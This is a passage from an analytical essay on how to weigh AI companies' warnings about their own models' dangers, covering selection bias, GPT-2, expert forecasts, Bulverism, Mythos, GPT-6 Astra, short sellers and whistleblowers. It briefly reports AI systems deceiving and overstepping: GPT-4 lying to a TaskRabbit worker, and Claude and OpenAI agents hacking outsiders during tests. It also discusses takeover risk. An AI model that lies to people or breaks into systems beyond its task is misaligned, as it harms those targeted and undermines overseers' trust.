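AI researchers also differ from the debaters because nobody assigned them a side. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to put safety first founded Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, and people with similar views have gone to work there since. One of them, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In his post about the move, he discusses "AI-safety-focused people working at frontier AI companies" as a recognisable group with its own dilemma.

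When researchers prefer like-minded employers, a view can be much more common inside a firm than in its field, without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom think AI may well kill everyone. If one in ten of the worried researchers joins a firm founded on that fear, but only one in a hundred of the rest does, the firm has 10 worried employees and 9 others. More than half its staff then hold a view that a tenth of the field holds.

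A journalist who interviews the firm's staff will accurately report that most of them are frightened. But the interviews are mostly evidence of what kind of people the firm attracts. If the danger were imaginary and the same 100 researchers feared it anyway, the firm would look the same from inside.

Goedecke explains why people who fear a technology often build it. Many of them think that the first company to build a superintelligence will be able to stop everyone else, and that a well-designed superintelligence could protect humanity permanently. Anyone who accepts both premises has a reason to join the most careful company in the race. A commentary excerpted on the writer Molly White's website says that Anthropic "really believes" that it alone is sufficiently concerned about superintelligence, and that this excuses one decision after another.

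Selection also affects which arguments people hear. People who are persuaded by the argument that AI could cause human extinction may spend years refining it, while those who find it silly usually write one post dismissing it and go back to other work. After twenty years, the worried side has a large literature with detailed replies to common objections, but nobody has had the patience to develop some of the opposing arguments. A newcomer who reads all of this literature can weigh every argument in it fairly and still come away too confident of the danger.

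In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Among those who had thought about the question a lot or a great deal, it was 9%, according to a book review that Currier reproduces. Those researchers may have learned of the danger by thinking carefully, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. The survey results fit both explanations. The reviewer makes much the same point about Yudkowsky, whose estimate above 99% might reflect either monomania or unusually thorough engagement with the question.

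Yudkowsky and Amodei feared AI before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so the companies' profits can't be the original reason for their fear. Selection is still possible, because it requires the belief to come first. People can only gather around a fear they already have. Profit could also help sustain the belief, since a person may adopt it for intellectual reasons at 25 and hold on to it at 40 partly because their career now depends on it.

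Some critics treat the belief as a kind of faith. Prospect argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions surpass everyone else's understanding, and that the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Amodei makes a related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he says that some of the loudest voices in earlier debates used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He still thinks the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023.

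Selection makes agreement within the company weaker evidence for the belief, but it doesn't make the belief false. Many epidemiologists presumably chose their field because they were worried about epidemics, and epidemics are real.

### Bad tests, bad models of harm, and GPT-2

A team with no stake in the answer and a range of views can still be wrong about its own system. Its test may be too easy and overstate what the model can do, as when the target networks have hardly any defences. Or the test may understate the model's ability by allowing only one attempt at a task the model would manage on the fifth. Even a perfect measurement of what a model can do doesn't show whether anyone will use it to cause harm. Judging that also requires an account of how the harm would come about.

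Enough time has passed since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 to compare the company's fears about it with what followed. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. That February, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version and publish a much smaller one. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment.

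OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica. With the full model, OpenAI reported what it and its partners had learned. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

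OpenAI was largely right about what GPT-2 could do, since people found its text believable. But nine months later, the harm OpenAI feared had not visibly arrived. OpenAI had probably overlooked how little spammers and propagandists needed the help. They already had human writers and templates, and someone would have had to check GPT-2's text because it often drifted off topic after a few paragraphs.

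OpenAI's defenders can reply that the delay prevented some misuse by giving researchers time to build tools that detect machine-written text. This is possible, although the replica was available from August and no wave of abuse seems to have followed it either. They can also say that the worry was merely early, since later and much better language models made fake text cheap to produce. That would justify the general concern about language models, but not the claim about GPT-2.

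Sceptics at the time accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, but the absence of misuse does not prove them right. Little misuse would have followed if OpenAI's staff were honestly worried and had misjudged how propagandists work. The same is true if the company knew the model was harmless and wanted headlines, or if it thought misuse unlikely but wanted to practise caution before it built something worse, which is close to the reason OpenAI gave. The outcome is about equally likely under all three motives, so it does little to distinguish them. OpenAI's internal emails from January 2019 would have been better evidence of its sincerity than the spam statistics from November.

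### Sincere experts who disagree

The GPT-2 case shows how one group of people could have been sincerely wrong. Experts disagree about danger, so many of them must be sincerely wrong, even if we can't tell which ones.

Hinton and Bengio fear AI and LeCun does not, although the three shared a prize for the same work. Prospect reports that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." Other knowledgeable people are similarly divided. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, still puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence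 a fairy tale, though he thinks the companies' pursuit of it can still do damage.

All of these people seem to mean what they say. If Hinton and Bengio are about right, LeCun has sincerely missed one of the greatest dangers in history, and if LeCun is right, two of the most distinguished people in the field are sincerely raising a false alarm. In the notation of the previous section, the share of alarmed experts is evidence about $b_1$ if the danger is real and about $b_0$ if it isn't. We observe only one world, and we don't know which of the two rates we are seeing.

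Counting expert opinions also requires deciding who is an expert. The linguist Emily Bender complains in Prospect that journalists treat both the industry's optimists and its pessimists as authorities, and put outside critics in a "sceptics box". She is right that a poll of people who build AI would leave out those who study language, minds or institutions. A wider poll would better represent informed opinion, but it would probably show more disagreement, and would bring us no closer to knowing whether the danger claims are true.

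Perhaps public figures talk past each other, and sincere people would converge if they compared evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions) exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading others, so they had good reason to explain themselves.

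| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In the debating experiment, being on opposite sides changed the odds by a factor of about 1.3. A bias of that size cannot account for much of the disagreement. Selection may explain more, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. The superforecasters may have erred too, by giving too much weight to the fact that predicted catastrophes rarely happen.

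The institute tried again with a smaller group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would happen over decades, so few events in the next several years could settle it.

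Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, but the original tournament also asked about the near future, and the institute checked those answers in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

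This is some evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, and it should count against confident dismissals of the danger that assume slow progress. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will win the mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it. Across the tournament, the institute found no meaningful relationship between how accurate people's short-run forecasts had been and how high they put the long-run risks.

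People who have seen different evidence can reasonably give different probabilities, but that is a weak explanation for a gap between groups that spent months reading one another's reasons. At least one group must have weighed the shared evidence badly, and no test of honesty could have shown which.

### Which way a company's bias runs

The false beliefs discussed so far have mostly been false alarms. An obvious objection is that bias inside an AI company should instead lead staff to underestimate danger. Dangerous models invite regulation, lawsuits and delays, and working on them is awkward to explain to family. A person paid in Anthropic shares also has a financial reason to conclude that Anthropic's models are safe. If staff are frightened despite these incentives, perhaps they should be even more worried than they are.

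There is good evidence for the pressure this objection describes. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Coxon's warning could complicate Anthropic's coming stock-market listing. The Decoder quoted Mrinank Sharma, who wrote when he left the company that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that the company's leaders understate the danger. His main example is a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic, and came closest to an answer when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had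 put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which most people would call high.

Another example is Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and not as evidence that the model had bad goals, but later retracted this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the letter, along with Amodei's reply. Amodei pointed to costly precautions, including a delay to the company's Mythos model and very strict filters on biological questions, and Zvi accepts that these were expensive. He also reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but agreed with its conclusion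 that the risk was low.

Sacks accuses the same company of the opposite fault, exaggeration. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he said Amodei had a habit of giving legitimate concerns their most sensational form, citing Amodei's prediction about the loss of white-collar jobs. Sacks granted that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but he said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. He and Soares could both be partly right. A company might exaggerate claims that make its product sound useful, such as how soon AI will replace office workers, and play down those that don't, such as the risk of extinction.

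Soares's complaint also differs from the objection it seems to support. He says that Anthropic's leaders believe the danger is greater than they admit, whereas the objection is that working at Anthropic makes people believe the danger is smaller than it is. His complaint could be true even if the objection is false. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, selection has left the company's leaders believing 25%, and the press office has them say "not all that high". They would be understating their own views, but many listeners would still come away believing the danger is greater than the evidence supports.

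Listing incentives also cannot show whether a developer's staff overestimate or underestimate danger. Owning shares and facing launch dates plausibly push them towards reassurance. Recruiting people who are already worried, and giving people jobs that consist of looking for danger, plausibly push towards alarm. The net effect depends on how strong each pressure is, which has to be measured.

Researchers could adapt Murrie's experiment by giving a few dozen experienced evaluators the same logs from the same model. They could tell some that the developer was paying, tell others that a regulator was, and not tell a third group whose model it was. If the evaluators who thought the developer was paying found less danger than the third group, commercial loyalty would be biasing them towards reassurance, and the difference in scores would measure the bias. Researchers could detect the effect of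 selection by comparing the scores of evaluators who had worked in AI safety with those of evaluators who never had. They could also check developers' specific predictions to see whether a company had overestimated the danger, as when most of the misuses it feared never appear, or underestimated it, as when it keeps learning of its models' break-ins from the victims.

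## Why a self-interested alarm can still be true

Even a company that warns the public purely for profit can be right, because its reasons for speaking don't change what its model can do. Suppose a firm would announce that its new model can break into well-defended networks whether or not its staff believed it, because such announcements attract customers. The announcement is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so if 20% of such claims are true, the chance that this one is true stays at 20% after the announcement.

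People often learn of the motive only after they have taken the warning seriously. A reader who trusts the firm might think it is four times as likely to issue the warning if the claim is true as if it is false. The warning would then raise her probability that the claim is true from 20% to 50%. If she later sees a leaked memo in which the firm's managers agree to issue the warning whether or not the claim is true, she should go back to 20%. She has no reason to go lower, because the memo contains no information about the model, even though a drop of 30 percentage points can feel like learning that the model is harmless.

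Philosophers would call the memo an undercutting defeater. McGrath traces the term to John Pollock in *Undercutting Defeat*. An undercutting defeater removes the support that some evidence gave to a belief, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. If a driver learns that her oil light is stuck on, the light no longer supports her belief that the oil is low, but she still has to check the dipstick to find out whether she has enough.

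### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Someone who concludes from the memo that the model is harmless commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by its origin. C. S. Lewis named a similar error "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay. He imagined a five-year-old, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he could assume his opponents were wrong and explain what had led them into error, without ever refuting them.

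Lewis called this Bulverism, and illustrated it with a man who does his accounts and finds he has a large bank balance. A friend may suspect wishful thinking, but can only find out whether the money is there by checking the sum. If the sum is wrong, the man's wishes may help explain his mistake. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that Bulverism "tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons." An AI company can have both, because a test result it publicises to win customers may still be sound.

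The origin of a belief is sometimes good evidence, though. The philosopher Kevin Klement argues that reasoning from origins can be legitimate, and is far more likely to succeed in supporting a belief than in discrediting one. The likelihood ratio helps explain why. If an engineer's belief came from reading a model's logs carefully, she would probably not hold it if it were false, so its origin supports it. A belief that came from a wish for higher sales would exist whether or not it was true, so its origin is not evidence either way. An origin counts against a belief only if it produces that belief more often when the belief is false, and few people who expose a company's motives try to show that.

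Kayser-Bril (2026) makes one of the more detailed arguments from motive in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a better method, which is to draw attention to future catastrophes while politicians try to regulate discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By that September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

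This history may show that talk of extinction was useful to the companies. It doesn't show whether AI could cause extinction, and Kayser-Bril offers little on that beyond saying that the executives rely more on *Terminator* than on facts. The tobacco case also illustrates the order that Lewis recommended. We know that cigarettes cause cancer because researchers compared smokers with non-smokers. Nobody could have learned this by studying tobacco executives, though the meeting at the Plaza helps explain why the industry denied it.

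Other critics argue from motive and also demand evidence. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender's complaint to the BBC about "unsubstantiated claims of power", which a company could answer by providing evidence. She also says that the warnings distract people from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made a similar point in the AFP article that The Star carried, saying that the real danger was present job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. They may be right about the distraction, but harm to workers today doesn't make a dangerous future model less likely, and a government may have to deal with both.

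### When the company holds the only evidence

Lewis's friend could ask to see the accounts. Outsiders often can't make a similar check on an unreleased model, because the developer holds the model, the logs and the test results. This gives sceptics a good reply to the charge of Bulverism. If the developer's word is the only evidence for a danger claim, and that word is worthless as evidence, the claim is no more probable than it was before the developer made it. A sceptic who already thought the danger improbable may go on thinking so without refuting the claim.

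This is correct, but it moves the disagreement to the prior, which needs its own defence. Models have been getting better at finding security flaws, so the next model will quite likely be better than the last, even if nobody announces it. The forecasting tournament found that people start from very different priors about human extinction. Even a modest prior can be enough to act on. A hospital that saw a 20% chance that criminals would soon have a much better tool for breaking into its computers would be wise to update its software.

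Sceptics can sometimes justify going below the prior if the developer could easily have proved its claim but did not. Suppose developers publish details outsiders can check for 70% of their true claims, and details that look equally good for 20% of their false ones. The absence of details then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, which lowers a prior of 20% to about 9%.

However, details of an unrepaired security flaw would help criminals, so a responsible developer may keep them private. If developers published details for only 30% of their true claims for this reason, the ratio would be 0.875, and the probability would fall only to about 18%. Silence is therefore weaker evidence against a claim about hacking than against, say, a claim that a model deceives its users, which a developer can usually document without helping criminals.

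### Dangers that exist and are exaggerated

A company that wants to frighten people can usually exaggerate a real danger, which is easier than inventing one and harder for others to expose. Outsiders then need to ask both whether the danger exists and whether it is as large as the company claims.

In an invented example, a model has a 50% chance of posing no unusual danger, a 40% chance of posing a moderate one and a 10% chance of posing a severe one. Its developer likes to sound alarming. If the developer finds a moderate or severe danger, it announces a severe one 80% of the time. If it finds none, it does so only 10% of the time, because it would have no evidence to show anyone who asked. The developer then announces a severe danger.

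| What the model poses | Probability before the announcement | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| No unusual danger | 50% | 11% |
| A moderate danger | 40% | 71% |
| A severe danger, as announced | 10% | 18% |

The probability of at least some danger has risen from 50% to 89%, although the developer's literal claim is still probably false. Someone who believed the announcement would be too frightened, but dismissing it because the developer exaggerates would mean missing a danger that very likely exists.

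OpenAI probably exaggerated by omission in its account of GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) traces the story to GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. The system card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because fear is the best advertising available.

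GPT-4 did produce a plausible lie that served its task, and that was worth knowing. But most people heard that it had devised and carried out the whole scheme alone, which is misleading because it had human help. Quanta's suggestion about advertising may explain why that help was left out, but readers needed the missing prompts to see what was wrong with the story.

### Altman, Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public, because it was too good at finding security flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the partners.

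In Core Memory's podcast interview *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, Sam Altman called Anthropic's claims about the danger of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared this to a company saying it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offering to sell you a shelter for $100 million, if it accepts you as a customer. He said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify this. But he also granted that some safety concerns were legitimate, and that very dangerous models would have to be released differently. He was therefore criticizing how Anthropic used the danger, and he left open how much danger there was.

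Anthropic had something to gain. The announcement brought publicity to a model that almost nobody could try, and Glasswing strengthened its ties with some of the world's largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to go public, and The Star reports that they announced preliminary filings in early June. But Anthropic gave up general sales of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security. Altman's joke also got the direction of the money wrong, since Anthropic gave participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos. Companies often use free credits to win customers, though, so the credits don't rule out a marketing motive.

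Altman had interests too. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, so it would benefit if people thought Anthropic's announcement of an unusually powerful model was a sales trick. The relationship between the companies was also bitter. Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in the same interview Altman suggested that Anthropic's way of talking about OpenAI had contributed to the climate before an attack on his home. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute Altman's charge as well as Anthropic's warning. Lewis saw this problem with Bulverism, which each side can use against the other until nobody is reasoning.

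Altman continued to criticize Anthropic. When it later ran an advertising campaign inviting hard questions about AI, he complained that the company withheld access from people it did not deem worthy, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman mocks Anthropic's ‘hard questions’ campaign*. Then OpenAI reached a similar point with its own model, GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

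A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI described several tests behind its decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of the protected part of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a hardened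 operating system.

If OpenAI reported these results accurately, they are good evidence of a serious danger. They are weaker evidence that Astra meets the first Critical condition. That condition requires success against many systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described concern one browser and one operating system. The second condition doesn't require many systems, but it does require Astra to work from only a general goal, and OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether Astra did so in those assessments. OpenAI may well have had more evidence, but the announcement alone supports the claim that Astra is dangerous better than it supports the Critical label.

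OpenAI's motives were as mixed as Anthropic's. Being the first company to place a model at its highest level of danger is flattering, and two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI also needed to look careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But the label also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed the release and limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would obstruct some legitimate work on repairing flaws, and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

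Altman's company now restricts access on grounds much like those he mocked. Calling him a hypocrite is only partly fair, because he had said in April that dangerous models would need special treatment, and OpenAI did release most of Astra's functions widely. Any hypocrisy on his part would not change what the software can do. Mythos can find the same number of flaws whether Anthropic planned the announcement entirely as an advertisement or made it with regret, and the same is true of Astra.

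OpenAI's results slightly support Anthropic's earlier claim. They suggest that models of this generation can find and exploit serious flaws, which makes it more plausible that Mythos could do so five months earlier. But they concern a different model from another company with something to sell, and the independent tests of Mythos are much better evidence.

### Short sellers

People have long profited from raising alarms in financial markets. A short seller borrows shares in a company, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. An activist short seller also publishes accusations against the company, and makes money if enough investors believe them. The motive is strong and open, yet investors and prosecutors don't treat it as a reason to ignore the accusations.

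In September 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research accused Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen trucks, of deceiving investors. General Motors had announced a partnership with Nikola two days before. Hindenburg disclosed that it had bet against Nikola's shares. Among other things, it alleged that a truck shown moving along a road in a Nikola video could not move under its own power, and that the company had towed it to the top of a slope and let it roll down.

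Nikola replied that Hindenburg was trying to manipulate the market for its own profit. Hindenburg did stand to profit, but that had no bearing on whether the truck had a working engine. Nikola's only response about the video was that it had never claimed the truck was moving under its own power. Its founder, Trevor Milton, resigned within two weeks. In 2021 Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator, and in 2022 a jury convicted Milton of fraud. President Trump pardoned him in 2025, sparing him a four-year prison sentence, but the pardon did not change the evidence about the truck.

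Hindenburg might have been an unusually good short seller, so studies of many cases are more useful. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that had misrepresented their finances. They found that short selling of these companies' shares rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and rose most where the misconduct was severe. Short sellers were evidently detecting real misconduct while trying to profit from it.

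However, in *Short and Distort* (2020), a study of 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies published between 2010 and 2017, Joshua Mitts found that share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply recovered. This suggests that many of the accusations were false or exaggerated. Mitts also found signs that authors who had lost credibility came back under new names.

Neither study gives the share of published accusations that proved true. Karpoff and Lou measured trading, while Mitts measured prices, which can recover even when an accusation is true. A precise share would be hard to calculate because many accusations never get a proper investigation. But together the studies suggest that people seeking profit may provide either good or bad information. Hindenburg relied on its reputation and would have lost business by being wrong too often, while the writers Mitts studied could discard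 the names they published under.

AI companies can't easily change their names, so a record of false alarms should make them somewhat less credible. This penalty works best for claims that others can check soon, such as whether a model can break out of a browser. An executive who predicts a catastrophe for 2035 will benefit from the prediction for years before anyone can check it.

### Whistleblowers

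Employees may also report real wrongdoing because they hate their manager. Britain's whistleblower law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, originally protected workers only if they made their disclosures in good faith. A Mrs Street lost her job after accusing her manager of misconduct. The employment tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed her allegations but found that she had acted out of personal antagonism, and in 2004 the Court of Appeal held that the Act therefore did not protect her.

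This rule gave employers a reason to investigate the worker's feelings instead of the allegations. Parliament changed it in 2013. Good faith is no longer a condition of protection, though a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to a quarter if the worker did not act in good faith. The worker must still reasonably believe that the disclosure shows a kind of wrongdoing listed in the law and that making it is in the public interest.

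In the explanatory introduction to Directive 2019/1937, the European Union similarly says that a person's motives for reporting should be irrelevant in deciding whether to protect them (Recital 32). The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. The directive therefore protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who knowingly report falsehoods.

Legislators therefore no longer test a whistleblower's motive, but they still require sincerity. A spiteful employee can sincerely believe an accusation, and the directive protects her if she had reasonable grounds. It doesn't treat the accusation as proven, so the organisation or authority that receives her report has to follow it up, usually by examining documents and questioning other people.

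Unlike Mrs Street and Hindenburg, a company that warns about its own model controls most of the evidence an investigator would need. Hindenburg's readers could go and see the slope, and prosecutors could compel Nikola to hand over its records. Outsiders can still check some of OpenAI's claims about Astra. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who can check whether the flaws exist without forming an opinion of Altman.

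## What sincerity means for a firm with several motives

Mrs Street was one person, and an employment tribunal could ask her what she believed. But a company that warns the public has directors, researchers, lawyers and press officers, who may disagree about the danger and want different things from the announcement. The question of whether the company is sincere may therefore have no single answer, even if everyone who works there is honest.

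### Three executives and one warning

Legal scholars noticed a similar problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. Two think there was a valid contract, and two think the defendant's conduct would have breached it. But only one thinks both, so only one would find the defendant liable.

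Suppose an AI company's three executives, A, B and C, have to decide whether their new model makes attacks on hospital computers more dangerous. They agree that it does if and only if the model can break into hospital networks and attackers could not already break in with other tools.

| | The model can do it | Attackers could not do it already | The model adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
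| **B** | Yes | No | No |
| **C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive's views are consistent. B thinks the model works but that criminals already have software just as good. C thinks criminals have no such software but doesn't believe the model works. If the company adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

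Suppose the company warns that its model adds danger. If the company believes whatever most of its executives conclude, the warning is insincere, because B and C both reject it. If it believes whatever follows from the majority's view of each premise, the warning is sincere. An investigator with a perfect lie detector could question all three executives and learn what each believes, but she still would not know which of these two ways of determining the company's belief is right.

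The press office could also mislead people without writing any sentence that most executives reject. It could announce that the model can break into hospital networks, add that criminals have no such tool, and leave readers to draw a conclusion from the two claims.

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not remove the problem. They wanted a group's judgments to be complete (it accepts or rejects every proposition at issue), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). They then set three conditions for the procedure that produces those judgments:

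- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of views the members might rationally hold.
- Anonymity: nobody's views get special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure satisfies all three and always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. In practice, groups give up at least one of these requirements. The executives could let the chief executive decide, in which case the company believes the warning if A has that job and disbelieves it if B or C does. They could vote only on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, which is that the warning is true. Or they could require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on three propositions is sure to be consistent if it accepts only those with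 more than two-thirds support. Three executives would have to be unanimous, and since they agree on nothing in the table, the company would have no view at all. They could also keep talking until they agreed, though pressure from colleagues can produce agreement as easily as evidence can.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters. (An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public.) This resembles giving the decision to an authority, but the seven founders vote on how to use the share. If they ever voted on whether a model was dangerous, they could end up in the same position as A, B and C.

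The choice of rule also affects how strong a company's warning is as evidence. Suppose each executive judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the company warns exactly when its rule leads it to accept the conclusion. If both premises are true, a company that votes on the premises will warn 80% of the time, and one that votes on the conclusion 70% of the time. If the model works but attackers already have equally good tools, they will warn about 9% and 7% of the time. The likelihood ratios are therefore about 8.6 for voting on the premises and 10.3 for voting on the conclusion. If the executives judged correctly only 60% of the time, the ratio would be about 2 under either rule. In this example, the executives' accuracy affects the strength of the evidence much more than the voting rule does.

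*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes an empirical test and concludes that the dilemma matters for designing institutions but does not show that groups have minds of their own. If that is right, "the company believes" is only shorthand for facts about its members and its procedures. An outsider would then learn more by asking who thought the model worked, who thought criminals lacked the tools, and who approved the announcement.

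### Alarm and advertising

Executives who agree about a danger may still have different reasons for publicising it, and one person may have several. Coxon treated fear and marketing as alternatives when he wrote that the fear inside AI companies was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can express fear and also serve as marketing. A technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation sounds capable of routine tasks such as office email, and a company that hopes for a trillion-dollar valuation needs investors to think it owns something extraordinary. He points out that Elon Musk and others issued very similar warnings in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment.

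Serazio counts these warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This makes his argument hard to refute, but it also limits the argument to a warning's effect rather than the speaker's sincerity. Coxon could have made Anthropic's models sound more powerful while wishing that nobody would build them. The order of events since 2023 is weak evidence of that effect, because investors may have ignored the warnings and bought shares for other reasons.

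Alex Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology that warnings of extinction are bad for business, and that if the warnings were an attempt at marketing, they were "a massive failure". Politicians responded to the Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare their share sales.

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 partly tested his prediction that the warnings could hurt the share sales. The company sold its shares at $83, above its target of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day 17% higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The warnings didn't prevent the largest share offering in history, but they may still have lowered the price. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, while The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens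 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that people had been discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in early October. Technology shares in general fell between then and the offering, and nobody knows what investors would have paid if Coxon had left quietly.

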